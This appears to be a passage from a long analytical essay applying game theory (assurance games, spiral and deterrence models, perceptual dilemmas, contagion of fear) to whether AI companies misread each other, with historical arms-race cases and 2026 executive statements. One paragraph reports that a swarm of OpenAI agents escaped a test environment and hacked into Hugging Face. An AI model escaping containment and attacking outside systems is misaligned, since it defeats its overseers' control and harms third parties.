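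A belief about a rival can also change what a state wants. Glaser argues that a state interested only in its own security ordinarily has stag hunt preferences. But if its rival is greedy, meaning that the rival has motives for expansion other than security, the state may want to expand to make itself safer. It would then prefer exploiting the rival to cooperating with it, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Some game theorists objected that payoffs shouldn't vary with the type of opponent, and Glaser accepts that a better treatment would need a game with several periods. His point still makes it harder to find out which game AI firms are in. A company that expects a rival to break a pause later might say that it would use the pause to get ahead. Its answer would look like greed (T above R), even though its motive was distrust.

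### The deterrence model and the opposite mistake

An alternative to the spiral model, usually called the deterrence model, is that conflict comes from too little firmness. An expansionist state tests whether others will resist. If they make concessions, it concludes they are weak and demands more, until it demands something they can't give up. The result is a war that an early show of strength might have prevented. The deterrence model therefore implies a policy of visible strength, which would alarm a state that is only frightened. The spiral model implies concessions to calm a frightened state, but these would encourage an aggressor. To choose between the two policies, a government needs to know which kind of rival it has.

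Jervis thought that understanding the security dilemma could also do harm, because it makes leaders more likely to mistake an aggressor for a frightened defender. Many in Britain had come to believe that the First World War grew out of avoidable hostility, and this inclined the British to think that Hitler wanted only to correct legitimate and limited grievances. Their policy would have suited a Germany content with the existing order, but Jervis wrote that it "helped destroy Europe" when applied to Hitler.

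Which mistake is worse depends on the payoffs. In the original assurance game, needless suspicion lowers a firm's payoff by 1 (from 4 to 3) and misplaced trust lowers it by 2 (from 2 to 0), which is why the trust threshold there was two thirds.

A spiral changes this calculation. If a peaceful rival responds to racing by racing too, the suspicious firm gets a payoff of 2 instead of 4. Needless suspicion now loses the firm as much as misplaced trust does, so the threshold falls to one half. Jervis made a similar point about states. He wrote that when a state reacts quickly and severely to a rival's arms, the lost benefits of cooperation and the greater danger of arms races and war matter more than the price of its own weapons.

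The threshold also falls if the firm can correct misplaced trust before it does much harm. If a firm that held back against a hardliner would notice soon enough to lose only 0.5, it should hold back even if it thought its rival only 20 percent likely to be peaceful. Jervis thought that states which can survive being cheated can wait and see what others do, but a state that one surprise could destroy has to decide in advance. With S at −10, a firm that misplaces its trust loses 12, and the threshold rises to 86 percent even after allowing for the spiral. Much of the disagreement about AI companies is probably about whether a firm can recover after falling a few months behind a rival.

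### Plous's perceptual dilemma

The misperception thesis descends directly from the work of the psychologist Scott Plous, who argued that the nuclear arms race was a "perceptual dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a perceptual dilemma, both sides most want mutual disarmament, but each believes that the other most wants to be the only one armed. Here is the situation as American leaders would see it, with the illustrative payoffs above and the American payoff first.

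| As seen from Washington | Soviet Union disarms | Soviet Union arms |
|---|---|---|
| United States disarms | 4, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States arms | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

American leaders believe that their own payoffs are those of an assurance game but that the Soviet payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, so they conclude that the United States should arm. Soviet leaders believe the reverse and conclude that the Soviet Union should arm. In the true game mutual disarmament is also an equilibrium, but neither side can see it. As Plous put it, the players hold different views of the payoff matrix and neither view is right.

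The evidence in the 1985 article came from surveys of the US Senate and of people standing in for the Soviet political elite, and from a review of political declarations by both countries. Plous concluded that a perceptual dilemma might describe the arms race better than a prisoner's dilemma.

In a 1987 experiment, Plous had some participants play a prisoner's dilemma and others a perceptual dilemma, and varied their opponent's strategy. A "Status Quo" opponent matched what the participant did, while a "Disarmament Initiatives" opponent cooperated unconditionally at first and then began matching. The Status Quo strategy kept participants' behaviour, attitudes and emotions competitive in both games. Disarmament Initiatives produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma.

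This pattern is what one would expect if a false belief was holding people back. When someone arms out of suspicion and the opponent matches them, the opponent's arming seems to justify the suspicion, as the spiral model describes. Unconditional cooperation breaks this cycle because the participant sees the opponent disarm without a guarantee of the same in return. This removes the only reason to arm in a perceptual dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma it also offers a chance to exploit the opponent, which some participants presumably took. For AI firms, this implies that simply matching a rival's pace, which sounds fair and cautious, could preserve a race that neither side wants.

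After the Soviet Union dissolved, *The Nuclear Arms Race* (Plous, 1993) again considered whether the prisoner's dilemma or the perceptual dilemma better described the relationship between the superpowers. Researchers in Australia had meanwhile put the question to people outside the conflict, surveying federal parliamentarians, the Chamber of Commerce, and army and peace groups. These respondents more often saw a prisoner's dilemma than a perceptual dilemma, and they often thought both superpowers were aggressive.

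The Australian result, which looks like a failure to replicate, is hard to interpret. Australians had no stake in the conflict and may have seen it more accurately, or they may have made the mistake that Plous attributed to the superpowers. If people readily assume that every government but their own wants to exploit others, Australians would attribute that motive to both superpowers. A survey of outsiders measures how the two countries look to them, so it can't settle what either country wants.

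Plous's own survey has a more serious problem. A senator has good reason to say that he prefers mutual disarmament to American superiority, since this is the respectable answer, but he has no comparable reason to be generous about the Soviet Union. If both countries ranked their own superiority (T) first and judged each other correctly, a survey would still tend to find each side claiming to prefer mutual disarmament (R) while ascribing T to the other. The survey could therefore show the pattern that defines a perceptual dilemma even if the two countries were in a prisoner's dilemma. The same doubt applies to AI executives who say they would slow down if their competitors did.

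The sample adds uncertainty. The Senate has only a hundred members, and presidents and their advisers made most of the important decisions about nuclear forces. The stand-ins for Soviet leaders could report only what they thought those leaders wanted, and such second-order beliefs are as open to error as an American senator's. Public declarations can't make up for this, because governments write them to influence their audience.

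The experiment avoids these problems because the experimenter assigned the games. It gives fairly good evidence that an unconditional opening works better on people in a perceptual dilemma, but it can't show that the superpowers were in one.

By May 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union were close to agreeing on the main terms of a disarmament treaty, yet the negotiations failed. *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (Evangelista 1990) uses declassified American documents to argue that the United States did not favour an agreement at the time, and that the game was therefore not a prisoner's dilemma. On that account it wasn't an assurance game either, because the United States ranked no agreement (P) above a mutual one (R). On this evidence, a government could negotiate in public for years over an agreement it did not want, and Soviet officials who doubted American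 sincerity in 1955 would have been right.

### Three cases

The race for the first atomic bomb is often cited as a race against an imaginary rival. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. But in 1942 the German army gave up control of its uranium research, having concluded that it would not yield a weapon in time to affect the war. Late in 1944 an Allied intelligence mission called Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was not close to having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned that the Germans had given up, but nearly all his colleagues stayed, and the United States tested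 a bomb in July 1945.

The Allies had misjudged what Germany was doing, not what it wanted. Hitler's government would hardly have honoured an agreement not to build the bomb, so this was never an assurance game. The case is more relevant to the last claim of the misperception thesis, that the parties would show restraint once they knew the truth. The Manhattan Project continued after the reason for the race had disappeared, because by then it had acquired other purposes, including the war against Japan.

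The "missile gap" of the late 1950s began with a similar error about numbers. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence judged that the Soviets could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged such fears by boasting about mass production. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped American analysts reduce their estimate of the existing Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true figure was lower still. The United States nevertheless deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary responsible, said in a 1967 speech that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information, and that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one.

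McNamara's account fits the spiral model well, except for Khrushchev's role. The spiral model assumes that a peaceful state wants others to recognise it as harmless. Khrushchev wanted the Americans to overestimate his strength because he hoped to gain influence from missiles he didn't have. An AI company that exaggerates its progress to impress investors or recruits could also lead competitors to overestimate it, even if it intends no threat.

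The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American defence think tank, rejects the idea that the United States led an action-reaction arms race. It accepts that the two countries' programmes influenced each other, but points to American actions that led to Soviet inaction and American inaction that led to Soviet action. It also objects that the theory assumes other governments cannot decide for themselves what their security requires. The record after McNamara's speech gives this view some support. The American intercontinental missile force levelled off at 1,054 in 1967, while the Soviet force kept growing and had passed 1,500 by the early 1970s. These totals are consistent with Soviet leaders either catching up after years of inferiority or seeking superiority.

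Biological weapons are the clearest example of one side's restraint going unreciprocated. President Nixon renounced them in November 1969, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a convention that banned them but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet government then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 residents. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The outside world learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

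A supporter of the deterrence model would say that the Soviet Union exploited American trust, and that accurately describes what it did. But the United States had not relied heavily on trust. Nixon's government thought biological weapons added little for a country that had nuclear ones, so restraint was probably its best choice whatever the Soviet Union did, and misplaced trust did it less harm than it might have.

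Soviet motives are also less clear than the violation. Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the programme who later moved to the United States, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans were hiding a programme until he visited their former facilities in December 1991. If the leaders who ordered the expansion believed this too, they were matching a rival they wrongly thought was cheating; otherwise, they were taking advantage of one they knew had stopped. Early inspections of the closed American laboratories might have changed the minds of leaders who feared American cheating, but leaders who already knew the Americans had stopped would have learned only that their advantage was safe.

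## What AI firms say they want and what they believe about rivals

To show that AI firms misread one another, a researcher would have to measure what each firm prefers and what its rivals think it prefers, and find that the two differ. Plous attempted this for the superpowers. The AI firms said a great deal about their preferences in 2026, but most of it is too vague to show whether they are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. There is much less evidence of what they believe about each other, and it comes mainly from lawsuits and quarrels.

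### Stated preferences from January to July 2026

A firm's statement helps to identify the game only if it indicates whether the firm prefers R to T, that is, whether it would hold back if its rivals were sure to hold back whatever it did. Transformer reported that at Davos in January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the slower pace he wanted was not coming about because it is very hard to have an enforceable agreement in which "they slow down and we slow down". Like Hassabis, who supported a pause that everyone joined, Amodei ranked mutual restraint above a mutual race. His remark about enforcement suggests that he doubted whether the other side would keep its word, but a firm in a prisoner's dilemma would also want an enforceable agreement.

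In June, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow AI development down or stop it for a time. OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The two positions are compatible, but a suspicious reader at Anthropic could have taken OpenAI's as a polite refusal to act until a government did.

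*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, records that both companies had endorsed the employees' petition by the end of July. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,171 signatories by one count, says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. That ranks the payoff when nobody slows down (P) above the payoff for slowing down alone (S), which is true in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game.

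Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause, only the option of one. Someone can want that option and still prefer, for now, that everybody race. The petition is therefore weaker evidence than the Davos remarks, although many more people signed it.

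John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave an unusual reason for signing. He wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Without common knowledge, a race can continue even in an assurance game. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI each privately learn that the other favours restraint. Anthropic may still race, because it doesn't know that OpenAI has learned of Anthropic's preference and so expects OpenAI to race out of fear. A public list of signatories removes some of that doubt. Schulman's comment comes fairly close to the misperception thesis, since creating common knowledge of something would have little point if everyone already took it for granted.

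The signatories are employees, however, and employees do not set a company's pace. Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, signed in July. In September his chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected a coordinated slowdown. A rival that inferred Meta's preferences from Zhao's signature would have trusted the company too much, whereas under the misperception thesis firms trust each other too little.

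### The declarations of 12 September

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of four companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Amodei published an essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that the companies needed to pace the frontier, and at 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

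Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says he changed his mind about slowing down because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and because OpenAI had disclosed in July that a swarm of its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thought calls to slow down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. In terms of the payoff models, R has risen because safety researchers can do more with the extra time.

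Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside assessors employee-like access to the company, whatever its rivals did. He did not commit it to limiting its rate of progress unilaterally. Those limits come at a later stage of his plan, which requires the companies in democratic countries to coordinate, and beyond that he wants an understanding with authoritarian governments. He argues that coordinated pacing would provide more time without the companies losing their commercial advantage. Here he again compares mutual restraint with a mutual race and leaves out the case in which Anthropic races while its rivals hold back.

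Amodei comes closer to comparing R with T in a passage about a possible speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. He wrote that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and might make development much safer, as quoted in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A person who weighs advantage against safety this way might well decline to race while others held back. But Amodei was writing about an agreement between the United States and its adversaries, and he may weigh the two differently for his own company.

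Altman wrote that progress should be slower than it could be, that safeguards have significant costs, and that pacing would be worth those costs. He added that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Taken literally, the quote means OpenAI would hold back even if its rivals raced, which would put it in neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game. That is hard to square with the petition his company had helped to word, which stressed the pressure not to slow down alone. More likely, he meant that OpenAI would keep to some minimum level of safety whatever its rivals did, which would still allow it to race above that minimum.

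In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the leader in a race is more willing than the follower to accept mutual restraint, because a pause preserves its lead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) describes Anthropic as currently winning the race, so its call for pacing fits ordinary self-interest. The same motive would not explain why companies behind Anthropic agreed, so their endorsements should be stronger evidence of willingness to accept restraint. Even so, they may not be evidence at all, because a company that had no intention of slowing down could easily have posted the same few words.

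### Two later positions

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

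A firm that prefers no superintelligence to an uncontrolled one may still be tempted to race alone if it expects to win and stay in control. Its preference therefore doesn't show that it would hold back if its rivals did, unless it also thinks that a lone racer would almost certainly lose control.

OpenAI suggested measuring capability by how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures on that measure and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected that companies could easily game it. The exchange is mild evidence of good faith, because people who expected no agreement would have had little reason to argue about how to measure compliance. It is only mild evidence because people who hoped to weaken an agreement would also have had a reason to argue about this.

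Zuckerberg rejected the idea that the firms need to coordinate. He wrote that every lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models at a safe pace, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe, without first asking other firms to do the same. The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he repeated his objection ten days later, saying that companies could pause over safety concerns and that demand pushes them to make their models safe.

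In the worked model, this means claiming that a firm bears enough of the harm from a disaster to make restraint its best choice whatever its rivals do. If Zuckerberg is right, the firms need neither trust nor a treaty. Askell and colleagues gave reasons to doubt that a firm would bear so much of the harm. The delay to Muse also concerned a product release, and a company can postpone a release while continuing its research at full speed.

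Zuckerberg also told Axios that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks others were discussing. A leader who thinks those risks are low will see less reason to give up a lead. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, places him closer to Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can". Nvidia sells to AI developers, so Huang's view is not evidence of their preferences. But Meta is a developer, and if restraint works only when every leading firm joins, the others have reason to worry about Zuckerberg's dissent.

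### What they believe about one another

Private correspondence is the best evidence of what AI firms believe about their rivals. The litigation between Musk and OpenAI made public emails from the company's founding years, when the rival its founders feared was DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. In early 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress, and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. In September 2017 two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Brockman, told Musk that they too worried that Hassabis could create a dictatorship through artificial general intelligence, and that they did not want to give Musk the means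 to become a dictator either.

OpenAI's founders attributed a dangerous ambition to Hassabis, and their fear helped create a new competitor. But the emails do not show that they mistook an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma. They feared what DeepMind would do with the technology if it won, which makes S very low. Altman considered the outcome in which nobody builds advanced AI but dismissed it as impossible. That is a belief about what people will do, and he could have held it even if he thought Hassabis wanted everyone to go slowly. Showing that the founders were wrong about Hassabis would also require knowing what he wanted in 2015, and his remarks at Davos came more than ten years later.

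Relations between Musk and OpenAI had not improved by January 2026. After Musk published an extract from Brockman's diary and accused OpenAI's founders of fraud, the company replied, according to Transformer, that he was trying everything he could to slow it down for his own benefit. Musk had given his rivals some grounds for suspicion. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and that July he launched xAI. Anyone at OpenAI who still suspected his motives in September could easily have taken his support for pacing as another attempt to gain an advantage.

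Remarks made during a lawsuit are partly meant for judges and the public, so they probably overstate how badly the parties think of each other. Outsiders' descriptions have a different weakness. Martin, for example, inferred the companies' view of their situation from their public behaviour and cites nothing they said about each other. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, he says they see it as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. That assurance would be useless in a true prisoner's dilemma, so Martin is describing an assurance game. If the executives think as he says, his description supports the misperception thesis rather well.

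Some people inside the industry think the companies' motives are worse than their statements suggest. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were racing straight towards self-improving superintelligence, according to Axios. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post by a supporter who missed the chance to sign the petition, attributes the companies' behaviour to market competition and the need to pay off their debts. By contrast, O'Callahan (2026) wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he believed all the fellow signatories he knew were sincere. Knowing them gives him decent evidence about their motives, but not about those of executives at rival firms.

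A survey could measure this directly by asking staff and executives at every leading company whether their firm should hold back if the others were certain to, and how they think people at each rival would answer. The petition covered neither question, and because people chose whether to sign it, the number of signatures does not show what share of all staff agree.

In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed their fellow researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced today's language models. In the NLP Community Metasurvey, respondents gave their opinions on disputed questions and then predicted how others would answer. Only 17 percent agreed that scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field, but on average respondents had predicted that 47 percent would. They had also underestimated how many of their colleagues thought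 linguistic structure important.

The survey's respondents read each other's papers, went to the same conferences and had no strategic reason to deceive each other. If they could be wrong by 30 points, executives who meet mainly as competitors could easily be too. Suppose a rival has a 20 percent chance of being a hardliner and a firm overestimates this by 30 points. The firm will put the chance at 50 percent, above the one-third cutoff in the original assurance game, and will race when it should have held back. The respondents, though, were guessing at colleagues' scientific opinions rather than competitors' motives. The survey shows that informed people can badly misjudge their peers, but it gives no reason to think that AI firms misjudge each other in the direction the thesis requires.

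### What the firms did

A firm's actions can reveal preferences that its statements leave unclear, but only if the firm had a choice. In the summer of 2026, the US government made Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks and made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, according to Nolan. Neither delay shows that a company wanted to slow down. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach is more informative. Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training, Axios reported, and OpenAI also withdrew the research prototype involved. The pause suggests that OpenAI will slow down somewhat after a sufficiently alarming accident in its own systems. It is weaker evidence about whether OpenAI would slow down because its competitors had.

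OpenAI made a more visible sacrifice in September, when Altman announced that it would not sell shares to the public in 2026. He said it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. An offering could have raised a great deal of money, so the delay probably had a real cost. But it did not directly limit how fast OpenAI could improve its models, and OpenAI may have had other reasons for staying private. Anthropic kept preparing for its own offering. Karpf concludes that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. That may be too harsh, because if Anthropic is in an assurance game and expects its rivals to race, giving up capital would weaken it without making anyone safer.

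AI firms kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, on 18 November. Releases are an imperfect measure of restraint, because companies had probably begun work on some of these models before September, and because they don't release every model they build. In late November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), that Anthropic and OpenAI held models far more powerful than their public ones. A company that withholds a dangerous model protects the public from it, but may still be racing if it uses that model to build the next one. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

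By early December there was no clear sign that the leading firms had slowed the growth of their models' capabilities. There had been some sacrifices, mostly by OpenAI, but none amounted to restraint in the sense used in the simple games.

### Regulatory capture, Sacks's challenge and China

Many critics think the firms had other reasons for calling for a slowdown. One charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which wants the government to make its competitors do the testing and auditing it already does. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that the real reason could be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI are spending their investors' money. According to Axios, New York Assemblymember Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's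 efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI says it supports state laws that strengthen AI safety.

David Sacks chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March. On 12 September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace frontier AI development voluntarily, without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". He told the companies to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", as quoted by Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Two days later he told Bloomberg that the companies seemed to be bargaining over their basic duty to make safe products, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026).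 He was willing to accept narrow rules on transparency and auditing, as long as the auditors were truly independent. He also suggested that Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

If a firm refused Sacks's challenge to slow down alone, that would not show that its concern was a pretence, because a firm in an assurance game will also refuse if it doubts that others will follow. Slowing down alone would be evidence of sincere concern, since a firm interested only in capturing regulators would be very unlikely to do it. Sacks makes a better point when he addresses the two companies together. He considers the industry a duopoly, and if it were one, each company could slow down a little and see whether the other followed. They would not need a treaty, and they probably would not need an antitrust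 waiver if they made no agreement. But the presence of Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta makes this riskier than he suggests.

His word "cartel" also implies a prisoner's dilemma, because a cartel's members all gain if they restrict output together, but each gains more by selling extra while the others hold back. If the firms wanted a slowdown mainly to save money, as Wimbish and Dayen suspect, each would be tempted to cheat and voluntary pacing would soon collapse. Sacks's remedy is therefore most likely to work if he is wrong about the firms' motives, though he does not draw this conclusion.

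Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety, according to ABC News. A few days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI had said that it supported working with other frontier companies with or without the government's help. Amodei argues that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. He responds to the charge of regulatory capture only by saying that Anthropic has long argued for regulation despite such accusations. A long record makes it less likely that he invented his concern for the occasion, but it can't rule out self-interest, because a company can sincerely support a policy that also benefits it.

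The firms also cite China as a reason to limit their restraint. Berkowitz quotes Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead those in authoritarian countries, chiefly China, because if they slowed down more, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said more bluntly that the United States couldn't pause because the Chinese wouldn't.

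Amodei's limit leaves American companies some room to slow down. If they were nine months ahead and worked at half their normal speed, they would lose half a month of their lead every month, so the lead would last a year and a half. That assumes Chinese developers keep a constant speed. If Chinese developers depend partly on copying American models, they would slow down too and the lead would last longer. American firms could therefore show each other considerable restraint without any promise from Beijing, though less as their lead shrank.

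The argument also treats Chinese developers as hardliners. They may be, but that belief about rivals also needs evidence, and Amodei's and Bessent's statements are evidence only of what Americans think. Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was having a similar moment of alarm, but public silence under tight political control is a poor guide to what Chinese researchers or officials would accept.

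### Three explanations after the declarations

By the evening of 12 September, the leaders of four major developers had each publicly endorsed a slower pace. Three explanations of the race make different predictions about what would happen next.

| Explanation | What to expect after the declarations | What a firm would do if it could see its rivals holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Misread preferences | If firms believe the declarations, they soon slow down. If they don't, the race continues. | Slow down |
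| Doubt about actions | The pace changes little, but firms want ways to observe and enforce restraint. | Slow down |
| A real prisoner's dilemma | The pace changes little. Firms support rules that bind everyone and avoid slowing down alone. | Keep racing |

The simplest version of the misperception thesis, that the leaders misjudged only each other's preferences, does not fit the events well. If that had been their only mistake, and they had believed what they read on 12 September, the main obstacle to restraint would have disappeared that evening. Twelve weeks later there was little sign of a slowdown. A defender of the thesis can reply that the leaders did not believe each other, which the history between Musk and OpenAI makes plausible, or that large organisations take longer than twelve weeks to change course. The declarations were also vague. Berkowitz wondered whether the companies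 agreed on what "slow" meant, and a firm can't match its rivals' restraint until it knows what counts as slowing down.

Doubt about what rivals will do fits the evidence better. Amodei put outside assessors first in his plan because they would make commitments verifiable, and Altman promised to admit them too. The dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic in late November and early December was about how to measure capability. The number of firms adds to this doubt. If a company thinks each of four rivals is 90 percent likely to hold back, and treats their decisions as independent, it should put the chance that all four will at 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. That is just below the two-thirds threshold of the original assurance game, so the company could still race even if it believed every rival's declaration.

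A real prisoner's dilemma fits the evidence almost as well. Firms that preferred racing while others held back (T) to mutual restraint (R) would also have praised mutual restraint, asked the government to bind everyone and kept releasing models, all of which happened. The offer to admit assessors counts somewhat against this explanation, since a firm that meant to race in secret would prefer to keep them out. But the offer is only weak evidence until assessors have worked at the firms for some time.

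The events of autumn 2026 do little to settle which of the three explanations is right, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an observer initially considers the three explanations equally likely. The observer thinks the race had a 50 percent chance of continuing for twelve weeks after the declarations if the firms had misread each other's preferences, 90 percent if they doubted each other's actions, and 95 percent if they were in a real prisoner's dilemma. Seeing the race continue should then lower the probability of misread preferences from 33 to 21 percent and raise the other two to 38 and 40 percent. Those two remain nearly level because they predict the same behaviour. The inputs are guesses, but similar ones would give a similar result.

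Outside assessors could eventually help to show whether a firm is racing because it doubts that its rivals will slow down or because it is in a real prisoner's dilemma. If they confirmed that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had slowed down and were committed to staying slow, and OpenAI then sped up, it would be hard to argue that OpenAI had preferred mutual restraint (R) to racing ahead alone (T).

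## How planning for the worst turns a small doubt into a race

A small chance that any given rival is a hardliner can lead all firms to race, even though nearly all of them prefer mutual restraint and none is wrong about the others. Bank runs start in a similar way. A depositor who doesn't need her money will still withdraw it if she expects other depositors to, and she may expect that because a few of them do need cash. The economist Thomas Schelling described this kind of reasoning in 1960, and Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, worked out when it leads to an arms race.

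### How the fear spreads

In the model, two countries decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. Each knows its own cost of acquiring them, in money or otherwise, but not its rival's. For an AI firm, the cost of racing (c) could include computing power, staff who leave in protest, and the added risk of disaster as the firm's leaders see it. Any benefit the firm would get from racing regardless of what its rival did, such as prestige, reduces c. Outsiders can only guess at c, because it depends on what the leaders care about.

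Suppose c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Mutual restraint (R) is worth 0 to a firm, racing alone (T) is worth 1 − c, a mutual race (P) is worth −c, and restraint against a racing rival (S) is worth −10. A firm with c between 1 and 10 has the preferences of an assurance game. A firm with c below 1 is a hardliner. It prefers racing alone to mutual restraint and would race whatever its rival did.

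Let q be the chance that the rival races. Racing is worth (1 − q) − c on average and restraint is worth −10q, so a firm races if

c < 1 + 9q.

If firms expected no one to race, only the hardliners, who make up 10 percent of firms, would race. Every firm knows this, so q is at least 10 percent and firms with c below 1.9 race too. That brings the share of firms racing to 19 percent, which raises the cutoff to 2.71 and the share to 27.1 percent. Each round draws in a tenth of the firms still holding back, until all of them race. This happens even though nine in ten firms prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, and in 81 percent of pairs both firms do.

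Baliga and Sjöström give a general condition for this result. Let F(c) be the chance that a rival's cost is below c, and let d be a firm's loss from holding back when its rival races. A race is the only equilibrium if F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost c. This means that any firm that expects all firms with lower costs to race will race as well. The number of hardliners does not appear in the condition. If racing alone gained a firm 0.01 instead of 1, only one firm in a thousand would be a hardliner, but every firm would still race in the end.

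### What stops it

If c is instead spread evenly from 0 to 20 and everything else stays the same, hardliners make up 5 percent. The share of racers rises to 7.3 percent in the next round and 8.3 percent in the one after that, and it stops rising at about 9 percent. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, derive a formula for the stopping point. With these payoffs, the final share of racers is 1/(C − 9), where C is the highest possible cost.

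| Highest possible cost (C) | Hardliners | Firms that hold back even against a racer | Firms that end up racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 11 | 9% | 9% | 50% |
| 12 | 8% | 17% | 33% |
| 20 | 5% | 50% | 9% |

The first two rows have nearly the same number of hardliners, but only the second has firms with costs above 10, which would hold back even if certain that their rival would race. Other firms are then less likely to meet a racer, so they have less reason to race themselves. One firm in eleven with costs this high is enough to halve the number of racers.

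A larger loss from being left behind has the opposite effect. If S falls from −10 to −20 while costs still run from 0 to 20, no firm would hold back against a racer, and they all race again.

The process also needs firms that are nearly hardliners. Suppose 5 percent of firms are hardliners and the rest have costs between 5 and 10. The hardliners raise the cutoff only to 1.45, and none of the other firms has a cost that low, so the process stops at once. According to Baliga and Sjöström, this is why Kydd's earlier model of the spiral has no such contagion. It contains only greedy states and security seekers, and when greedy states are rare, security seekers have no need to arm. Two security seekers could still race if each expects the other to, but they could also both hold back.

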